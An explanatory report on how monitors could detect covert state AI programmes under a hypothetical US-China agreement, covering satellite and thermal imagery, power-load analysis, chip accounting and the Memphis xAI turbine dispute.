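# Detecting covert AI programmes: accurate warnings, false alarms and compromised sources

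## What monitors look for and how a warning can be right or wrong

A covert AI programme is AI development, or the computing capacity for it, that a state hides in breach of an international agreement. Detecting one is a branch of arms control verification, which checks whether the parties to an agreement keep it. States have done this for decades with nuclear tests, missiles and chemical weapons, but they have hardly begun with AI because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have not agreed on any limit that would need checking. Evidence on how well AI verification would work is therefore limited to a small research literature, some practical experience in tracking commercial data centres, and the record of the older treaties.

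In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so somebody would have to visit the site of a doubtful reading. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and Washington wanted seven. According to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, neither number came from a technical expert, and both were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Data centres are easier to monitor than explosions in one respect, because a building stays in place for years and a monitor can look again.

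### The reference agreement

The article then sets out a deliberately demanding reference case. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any AI training run (the long calculation in which a model learns from data) that exceeds a set quantity of computation on specified chips, and let the other side monitor it. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and request access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach, although access always exposes some secrets. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be.

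This assumes that both states prefer mutual warning to surprise, but they may not. A state that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to give warning of it. The two-party version also leaves out other countries that host chips or rent out computing capacity, and a real agreement would need their cooperation.

### Why large-scale AI leaves traces

Training a leading model takes far more hardware than an office can hold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. Somebody has to buy those chips from a concentrated supply chain, build or convert a building for them, supply it with a lot of electricity, remove the heat and hire staff. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues,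 2024) matches methods to most of these steps: customs and financial records for the chips, satellite images for the cooling units, infrared for the heat, grid data for the power and whistleblowers among the staff. It also lists ways to evade each method, such as putting the hall underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water.

A signature is an observable feature, such as cooling towers or a flat power load, that distinguishes one kind of site from others. Some signatures do this much better than others. The War on the Rocks article draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, with biotechnology fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI clusters fall in between because the building is conspicuous, but the same chips can serve permitted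 research, commercial products, intelligence analysis or a military programme.

Power is the trace that converts most directly into computing capacity, measured here in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. At 1 kilowatt each, 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 100,000 draw about 130 megawatts. Nvidia rates the H100 itself at up to 700 watts, but its standard eight-chip server can draw about 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, because it also powers processors, memory and network cards. Cooling the building adds more. The 1-kilowatt figure makes sense if the servers run below their maximum or use newer chips, which usually do more calculation per watt. A monitor who learns that a site draws 130 megawatts can therefore infer roughly 100,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents, or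 more if the hardware is recent.

Getting from capacity to a training run takes further assumptions. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The reference agreement leaves its threshold open, but Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, which will do for an illustration. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If a cluster achieves 40 per cent of that, then

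10,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second,

and the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With 100,000 chips it takes three days, and with 1,000 it takes more than nine months. At 1 kilowatt per chip the electricity comes to about 7 gigawatt-hours in all three cases. Wasil and colleagues propose exactly this kind of conversion from metered energy to FLOP, and warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. There is a further problem. The 7 gigawatt-hours might have gone into one forbidden run, or into several small permitted ones, or into answering customers' questions, and the meter reading would be the same.

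### Three breaches

An undeclared data centre is the breach that is easiest to observe from outside. The reference agreement limits training runs, not buildings, but it requires operators of large clusters to keep records, and a hidden cluster keeps none that the secretariat can read. A satellite image of an undeclared hall therefore supports an accusation about missing records well before it supports one about a training run. A state could also spread its chips over many small sites, and Baker and colleagues include these decentralised collections among the things a monitor has to rule out.

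An undeclared training run in a declared data centre is much harder to notice from outside, because the building is where its owner said it was and was already drawing power. To find the run, a monitor needs to know how many chips the site holds, how they are interconnected, how busy they are and what they are computing. Baker and colleagues describe how a monitor could learn this from security features on the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. They expect that a determined state could circumvent these methods until research has made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that has chosen its accomplices carefully. If one run is split among several firms or countries, each part may stay under the threshold,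 and the monitor then has to show that the parts belong together.

Forbidden research leaves the least evidence. The reference agreement does not forbid any research, and the survey by Wasil and colleagues focuses on two other violations, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training, though it mentions that an agreement might also rule out certain training algorithms. Research matters because it can make training more efficient. If a team discovers how to train an equally capable model with half the computation, a run that would have crossed the threshold no longer does. The work may need only a few researchers and a modest number of chips, so power use and heat are very weak evidence of it. Monitors would have to rely on people, documents and code, which is roughly what the inspections of AI developers proposed by Wasil and colleagues would examine.

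Refusing to cooperate can also be a breach. Many arms control proposals provide for challenge inspections, in which one party demands to visit a suspect site at short notice. Turning the inspectors away does not in itself reveal a cluster, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define the refusal as a procedural violation. They add that monitors could then presume the state is hiding a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

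### Where the evidence comes from

Satellites photograph sites and measure the heat they give off. Signals intelligence is the interception of communications and other electronic emissions. Human sources are people with inside knowledge, whether agents recruited by an intelligence service or employees who come forward on their own. Open-source intelligence comes from lawfully available material such as permits, company filings, commercial imagery and job advertisements.

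National technical means are the satellites, interception and other monitoring that a state runs itself, without the watched state's consent. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence, which were traditionally treated as separate. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on these methods. Wasil and colleagues call infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Baker and colleagues include human, cyber and signals intelligence among their six main layers of verification, but rate its effectiveness as unclear, and they list satellite images and open sources among the "less robust" supplements. Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups ask different questions. Baker and colleagues want to establish which models, data and code a state has used, which satellite images can't show, though satellites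 look considerably better for locating a data centre in the first place.

### Right and wrong alarms

Whatever the source, the monitor either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the watched state either is or is not in breach.

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach exists** | True positive: the hidden cluster is real | False negative, or miss: the cluster goes on running |
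| **No breach exists** | False positive, or false alarm: the site is something innocent | True negative: nothing to find, and no accusation |

A monitor knows whether it has raised an alarm but has to guess whether there is a breach. Missed breaches are especially hard to count because, by definition, nobody has noticed them. Lowering the standard of proof catches more real breaches but also flags more innocent sites. How far to believe a particular alarm depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of examined sites or states that are in breach before any new evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if there is a breach than if there is none.

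The table also leaves out time. Wasil and colleagues ask for warnings that are "early" as well as reliable, meaning they arrive before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. By the arithmetic above, a cluster of 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. An alarm the following month would be a true positive but come too late to stop the run.

Monitors can raise a false alarm or miss a real programme because of an honest error or because the watched state deceived them. If analysts report an unlisted site with a steady load of 130 megawatts as a hidden training cluster, and later learn that it is a cryptocurrency mine, they have made an honest error. The evidence fitted both explanations, and nobody misled them. In a deception, the state deliberately alters what a monitor observes. It might build cooling towers beside an empty hall to provoke a useless inspection, or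 pipe a real cluster's heat into a lake so that the infrared image shows nothing. In both cases the satellite accurately records a scene that the state has arranged to mislead analysts.

A source is compromised when the watched party has discovered it, controls it or feeds it information, whether or not the monitor knows. An engineer who reports on chip deliveries may be writing what a security service dictates. Or the service may have discovered him and left him alone, in which case everything he has sent so far could be true. A compromised source's reports can therefore be accurate, but there is no longer a reason to trust them, and the watched party can choose when to introduce false ones.

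The monitor's next step should depend on whether the mistake was an honest error or the result of deception. A second look with a sharper camera will often clear up an honest error. It helps much less against a decoy built to fool cameras, where a different kind of sensor would work better. If the source is a controlled agent, further reports from that agent only reinforce the mistake.

### What agreements exist now

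As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI and a plan for an incident channel, neither of which includes any verification. The dialogue goes back to Donald Trump's state visit to China in May, after which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold formal talks on AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the ministry's list of results from Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House wording, which ChinaTechNews.com quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's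 preferred name for the technology. Neither government's wording on AI limits development, requires either side to declare anything or grants a right to inspect.

The channel would carry only what each side chooses to report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it was meant to let either country promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The arrangements for this are not yet in place. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A state would be unlikely to disclose a covert programme through the channel, but the channel might prevent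 a false alarm if one country's AI agents strayed into the other's infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also do not appear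 to have announced that the November exchange under the dialogue took place. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

A separate accord between the White House and American AI companies provides for outside checks. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). China is not a party, and the auditors will work for the companies they audit.

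Few observers expect anything like the reference agreement soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Preparatory research continues nonetheless, some of it jointly. Five days after the two presidents met, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the two countries could turn governance goals into claims that each can check. Shih and colleagues caution that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and still need testing.

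## Finding data centres from satellites and aircraft

Overhead imagery is one of the few verification tools that a state could start using almost at once. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate both visual and infrared satellite surveillance as highly feasible within a year. No treaty body looks for AI data centres yet, but civilian analysts already do similar work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how a non-profit research institute finds and measures large AI data centres for a public database. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives two worked cases. Both deal mostly with companies that issue press releases and apply for permits. A state with a covert programme does neither, so these results probably overstate how well the method would work against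 one.

Most of the images are electro-optical, meaning the satellite records reflected sunlight and produces what looks like a photograph from above. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of 10 metres, so a building of 2,000 square metres fills 20 pixels, compared with 8,000 at a resolution of 50 centimetres.

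### Searching and identifying

Analysts usually have some idea of where to look. Epoch AI learns about sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, and then looks for them in the images. For example, its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched the county in Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and saw that the buildings there matched an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They find other sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio and came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site in the same business park.

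A data centre is hard to identify from its main hall alone, because many large buildings have flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI identifies data centres by the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The table draws on descriptions by Epoch AI and by a Federation of American Scientists author, who recommends a resolution of 50 centimetres or finer for recognising equipment.

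| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | What resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, new roofs | Bare ground, later a large pale rectangle | 10 m | Any big construction project |
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat or low-sloped roof | 50 cm | A warehouse, which has trucks and loading bays along its edges |
| Cooling towers | Rectangular blocks with a few large round fans on top | 50 cm | Towers that serve other large buildings |
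| Air-cooled chillers | Long boxes with a grid of small fans | Better than 30 cm to count the fans | Chillers at hospitals, hotels and offices |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, close to the hall | 50 cm | Storage containers |
| Gas turbines | Larger units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | Turbines at an ordinary power plant |
| Substation | Grey slab with steel frames, transformers and cables | 50 cm | A substation that serves a neighbour |

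These patterns have many exceptions. Substations in the United States usually stand in the open, but in China they are often inside a rectangular building, and in the United Arab Emirates operators may put them indoors because of the heat. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too. Some data centres draw their power from a plant many kilometres away and have no turbines of their own.

Loading bays help to distinguish a warehouse from a data centre. Factories may have their own substations and cooling equipment, so Scher and Thiergart expect them to be hard to distinguish from data centres in satellite images, although they think cooling may separate the two. Cryptocurrency mines are harder still, because they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night. American officials have identified 137 of them in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Rows of backup generators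 might distinguish a data centre from a mine, since a mine can stop when the power fails. But Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup power than they would need to run at full load, so a lack of generators is weak evidence that a site is a mine. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that a satellite image would show whether a confirmed data centre holds AI chips or ordinary servers.

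### Estimating capacity

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment is a rough gauge of the power. "If you want to estimate power, cooling is pretty useful," Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told the reporter for 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The institute's researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts the capacity of a unit from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate

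IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

IT power is the power that servers and network equipment use. The cooling overhead accounts for other sources of heat in the building, such as lighting. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole facility's power to IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

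An image of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, the model estimates 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit document for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts by the usual industry conversion.

Epoch AI had the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model came very close in both. Where its researchers had some other reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. They had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this is more a measure of fit than an independent test. They estimate that the model's figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. It could be wrong by a factor of two, because images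 from above don't show how fast the fans are running.

Bigger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The researchers caught the mistake because the figure was implausible for a building of that size, but they might have missed one that inflated the estimate by half. The model also can't be applied to Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips get more densely packed, but for now a large AI facility can lack the most useful signature even when nobody is trying to hide it.

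Analysts can also estimate a data centre's power from its substations. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published an annotated satellite image of the area around xAI's Colossus data centre, showing an existing 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. The Federation of American Scientists study infers from an October 2025 image that a third substation, about as big as the planned one, would also supply about 150 megawatts. This agrees with the utility's figures, but the comparison was made after the fact, since the utility had announced the extra 150 megawatts in May 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the same site, based on cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

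To estimate a site's computing capacity from its power, an analyst has to know which chips it holds. Epoch AI usually infers this from what the site's owner was buying about three months before the hall opened, which works for Google or Microsoft but would not work for a site whose owner is unknown. Epoch AI puts Google's Omaha site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. As Google installs newer chips, Epoch AI projects that the site will reach 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. An analyst who estimates an unknown site at 100 megawatts of IT power, but does not know which of these two mixes of chips it holds, could put its capacity anywhere from 84,000 to 229,000 H100-equivalents. Allowing for a 1.4-fold error in the power estimate widens the range to between 60,000 and 320,000.

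In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing power and AI policy, argued that satellite imagery has limited value for tracking the spread of computing capacity, because it is hard to extract the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists study accepts that images cannot show the chips inside a building, but replies that they can still independently verify visible infrastructure and construction progress, and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI has since answered the objection about power fairly well, at least where the cooling is outdoors and the analyst recognises it. The number and type of chips are still hard to determine at any site without purchase records.

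### Following construction

Satellite images reveal more about a data centre's construction than its operation, because there is little to see except cars once the hall is finished. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add a roof and cladding, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. An analyst can date most of these stages from a series of images. Before the roof goes on, the foundations may also show where the rows of server racks will stand.

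A monitor who notices a data centre under construction may also have a year or more to ask questions before the first chip is switched on. A data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, whereas a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete the illustrative training run of 10²⁵ operations in three days. A state can shorten construction by converting an existing building, as xAI did in Memphis with a former Electrolux factory. It then skips the land clearing and steelwork, but still has to install new substations, cooling units and generators outside.

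Analysts can also use dated satellite images to check what companies say about construction progress. On 15 October 2024, Khazna Data Centers, the largest data centre builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, and said it had already broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the statement was accurate.

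On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. A sharper image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern side. That image was taken 18 days before the announcement, but images from 28 May and 10 June still show foundation work. The metal framing visible to the analyst was only nearing completion around August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In October 2024 the company promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

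Khazna claimed to have built more than it had, presumably to impress customers and investors. A state hiding a data centre would want to claim less, and might make no claim at all. The comparison at Ajman worked because the company had said where the site was and what stage it had reached, as states would have to under an agreement requiring them to declare data centres.

### What heat adds

Equipment can look the same in an ordinary photograph whether it is on or off. Thermal infrared sensors measure the heat that a surface gives off, so they can help show whether a site is operating. Scher and Thiergart suggest identifying data centres by how their temperature changes over the day. A data centre may stay within a narrow range because its chips and cooling run constantly, while an office building would warm up and cool down with its working hours.

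Until recently, civilian satellites produced rather blurred thermal images. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. At that resolution, one of the fans at Omaha would be less than two pixels wide, so an analyst could probably tell which part of a site is hot but could not count the fans by their heat.

Heat does not reveal what the chips are computing, or even that they are AI chips. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that SatVu advertised its interest in data centres with a thermal image of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. Water can also carry the heat away. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that thermal detection would probably work on an underwater data centre only in very shallow or calm water. According to the paper,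 satellites would probably be much more useful while such a site is being built, and small underwater microphones could help later on.

### The turbines in Memphis

The best-documented use of thermal images at an AI data centre comes from a dispute over air pollution. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began installing gas turbines at its Memphis site soon after the Chamber of Commerce announced the project in June 2024. Residents were the first to notice the turbines. In August the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group that later represented opponents of the turbines, asked the county health department for the site's permits. The department had none, according to the group's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

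On 9 April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published photographs from a chartered aircraft that showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre. In its accompanying press release, *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, the group put the turbines' combined capacity at 422 megawatts and accused the company of violating the Clean Air Act.

Nobody seriously disputed the count, but Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, who had been in contact with xAI, said most of the turbines were off. "There are 35, but there are only 15 that are on," he said, in a news report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. He said the others were in storage. A photograph could not show which turbines were running, so the group arranged a second flight on 24 April with a thermal camera and reported more than 30 in operation. The Guardian counted 33 giving off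 heat in the thermal images, as Willison (2025) noted on his blog. The images are strong evidence against the mayor's account for the time of the flight, but a single flight cannot show how often the turbines ran.

The company's main defence was legal. Willison quotes a consultant for xAI who said that temporary sources could stay in place for up to 364 days without a permit, and the health department agreed. The Federation of American Scientists study describes the 35 turbines as a clear violation of permits that xAI had been offered in 2024 for 15 temporary ones, but this does not fit the other records. No permit existed until 2 July 2025, when the department approved 15 permanent turbines, and the two sides disagreed about whether the temporary ones needed a permit.

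The temporary turbines were removed, but there are two explanations for why. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* explained that the site now had grid power from a new substation, and that about half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation was ready. The Southern Environmental Law Center says that xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after it received notice of a lawsuit on 17 June. Both explanations may be true. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines, which is within the permit's limit, but the reason for the change can't be determined from the image.

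Opponents appealed against the permit, but on 15 December 2025 the county's Air Pollution Control Board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning that there was no longer a live dispute to decide, according to Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI's turbine use* (2025). The Tri-State Defender reported that the removal of the temporary turbines had helped xAI's case. The company's lawyer called the law on such turbines "clear as mud", and the opponents' lawyers complained that the board had not considered the merits. A month later the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated that temporary turbines are not exempt, as Jacobs reported in *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*. A federal judge has since rejected a similar exemption argument in a lawsuit over xAI's turbines in nearby Southaven, Mississippi,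 according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, but there has been no ruling on the merits in the Memphis case.

The Memphis flights established within weeks how many turbines there were and that most of them were running, but the argument over whether this broke a rule lasted much longer. An AI agreement could lead to similar disputes if it left terms such as "temporary" or "operational" undefined. The flights also depended on access to the airspace. Aircraft can capture finer detail than satellites and photograph a building from the side, but a foreign government can refuse them its airspace.

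### Where the signature fades

A covert site might be much smaller than Colossus. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the visible signature changes as a facility shrinks, assuming about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The servers fit into roughly 2,000 square metres, so the main clue is a cooling system unusually large for the size of the building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. That 3 per cent is still many buildings, so the analyst also has to check whether the towers stand in a tall array on the ground, since an ordinary building would have a compact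 unit on its roof.

Standard designs for a data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 1 megawatt, use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices use the same kind of chiller. A data centre of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container with the sort of air-conditioning units found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings, so it has no visible feature that would identify it, even in the sharpest images.

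The main empirical support for this account is a data centre classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of larger facilities or the false-positive rate, and a search elsewhere did not find them. If the sample contained ten large facilities, finding all ten would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent. With a hundred, the lower limit would be 97 per cent. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads in a search of a million buildings. The sample also had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere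 in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that more effort, or the secret capabilities of an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites.

More efficient chips make a cluster of any given computing capacity harder to detect, because what a satellite observes depends on the heat the cluster produces. An agreement, however, would probably limit computation. At the efficiency that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 4.4 megawatts of IT power, which falls into that untested gap. A site just under 10 megawatts could hold nearly 23,000 H100-equivalents. A monitor who relied on cooling towers would therefore miss larger and larger clusters over time, even with equally good satellites and analysts.

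### Confirming a site and finding one

At Ajman and Memphis, analysts already knew where to look and used images to see how far construction had got or how many turbines were running. Finding a site that nobody has mentioned may be harder. In its study, the Federation of American Scientists warns that even hyperscale data centres, which it defines as those with at least 50 to 100 megawatts, may look too generic to find without prior knowledge of their location.

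This is in tension with Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. The two can be partly reconciled. A classifier can correctly identify a data centre in a picture, but somebody still has to supply pictures of the right places and check everything it flags. The Federation's study treats automated detection as mostly conceptual at present, and Clymer's results don't include a false-positive rate, so they are not enough to show otherwise.

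An image of the Ajman site from 3 May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units near a power station. This was the start of a 100-megawatt data centre. An analyst who saw the image at the time would have had no particular reason to look more closely, and would probably have needed several more images, taken over the following year, to tell the site from a factory.

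Epoch AI's database gives some idea of what can be found by combining public tips with images. It began with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). *AI Data Centers* reports that it had grown to 75 sites on three continents by August 2026, and by 3 December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and has not tried to find everything, so the remainder is not a miss rate. But it also acknowledges that some data centres are too obscure to turn up in news, rumours or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing capacity.

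A state could search more systematically. At the lowest commercial price that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, about 15 dollars per square kilometre, photographing all of China once would cost roughly 140 million dollars. A well-funded intelligence agency could afford that, although sharper images cost many times more and clouds would leave gaps. It would be harder to examine all the images, and to repeat the search every few months to catch new construction. It makes more sense to look for cleared land and new roofs in free, coarse images, buy sharp ones only of the candidate sites, and narrow the search with other evidence, such as electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten accordingly recommend satellites as a first filter, and Baker and colleagues expect the images to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

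All of this assumes that nobody is deliberately hiding a data centre. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think a monitor could rule out a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the larger one difficult to hide. A search that finds nothing is therefore reasonable evidence against an unconcealed 100-megawatt data centre in the area searched, but very weak evidence against a 1-megawatt one.

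## Tracing electricity, chips and public records

A data centre that looks like a warehouse in satellite images still draws power and uses chips that somebody had to buy. A monitor who can't find a hidden site in the images can therefore look for it in a utility's meter readings, chip companies' sales records, or the permits, contracts and job advertisements that any large project produces.

### What a flat load suggests

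Most commercial buildings use much more electricity by day than by night. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, because its owner earns nothing from idle chips. Someone with a utility's records could search for customers whose consumption is high and steady. Koopmanschap and Barten consider how far this would narrow a search, and the table gives their figures.

| Size of cluster | Continuous load | Data centres worldwide above that load | Other customers with a similar load |
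|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large campuses |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-sized businesses in the United States alone |

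Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim published the range of 335 to 1,325 in 2023 as a 70 per cent confidence interval. It is probably too low, because it misses many corporate and Chinese facilities, and companies have built a lot of data centres since.

Cryptocurrency mines are the most troublesome of the sites that resemble AI data centres. The 137 that American officials had identified by 2024 have a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. That much electricity could run about 10 million H100-equivalents at 1 kilowatt each, roughly half the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A steady load of 75 megawatts therefore makes an office block unlikely, but it is poor evidence that a site is training a model.

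Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with satellite images because the two are independent. The combination works well for detecting a cluster inside an ordinary-looking warehouse, which might pass a visual check but would still use a suspicious amount of electricity. It is less useful for ruling out innocent sites, because a cryptocurrency mine also draws steady power and has cooling equipment.

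Power monitoring also requires the utility to cooperate. A government hiding a data centre could refuse to hand over the records, or the site could generate its own electricity, so that the utility has no record of the load. Koopmanschap and Barten regard on-site generation as a relatively straightforward way to hide a facility of any size. They point out that American policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generation may make it normal, in which case a large site without a matching grid connection would no longer look odd.

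However, generators can make a hidden site easier to find. Gas turbines are visible from the air and give off heat, as xAI found in Memphis, and they need a pipeline or a steady supply of fuel. The risk of detection is much greater at 100 megawatts than at 1 megawatt, where one or two generators behind the building would look like a hospital's backup supply.

### Counting chips by subtraction

A monitor can also start from the chips. Very few companies can make them: the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. It is therefore easier to estimate how many AI chips exist than how many data centres do. The monitor then subtracts the chips it can account for:

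unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips traced.

Epoch AI does this with public information. Epoch AI works out sales mainly from chip companies' revenue and average prices, then divides them among owners using financial disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from this dataset:

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million.

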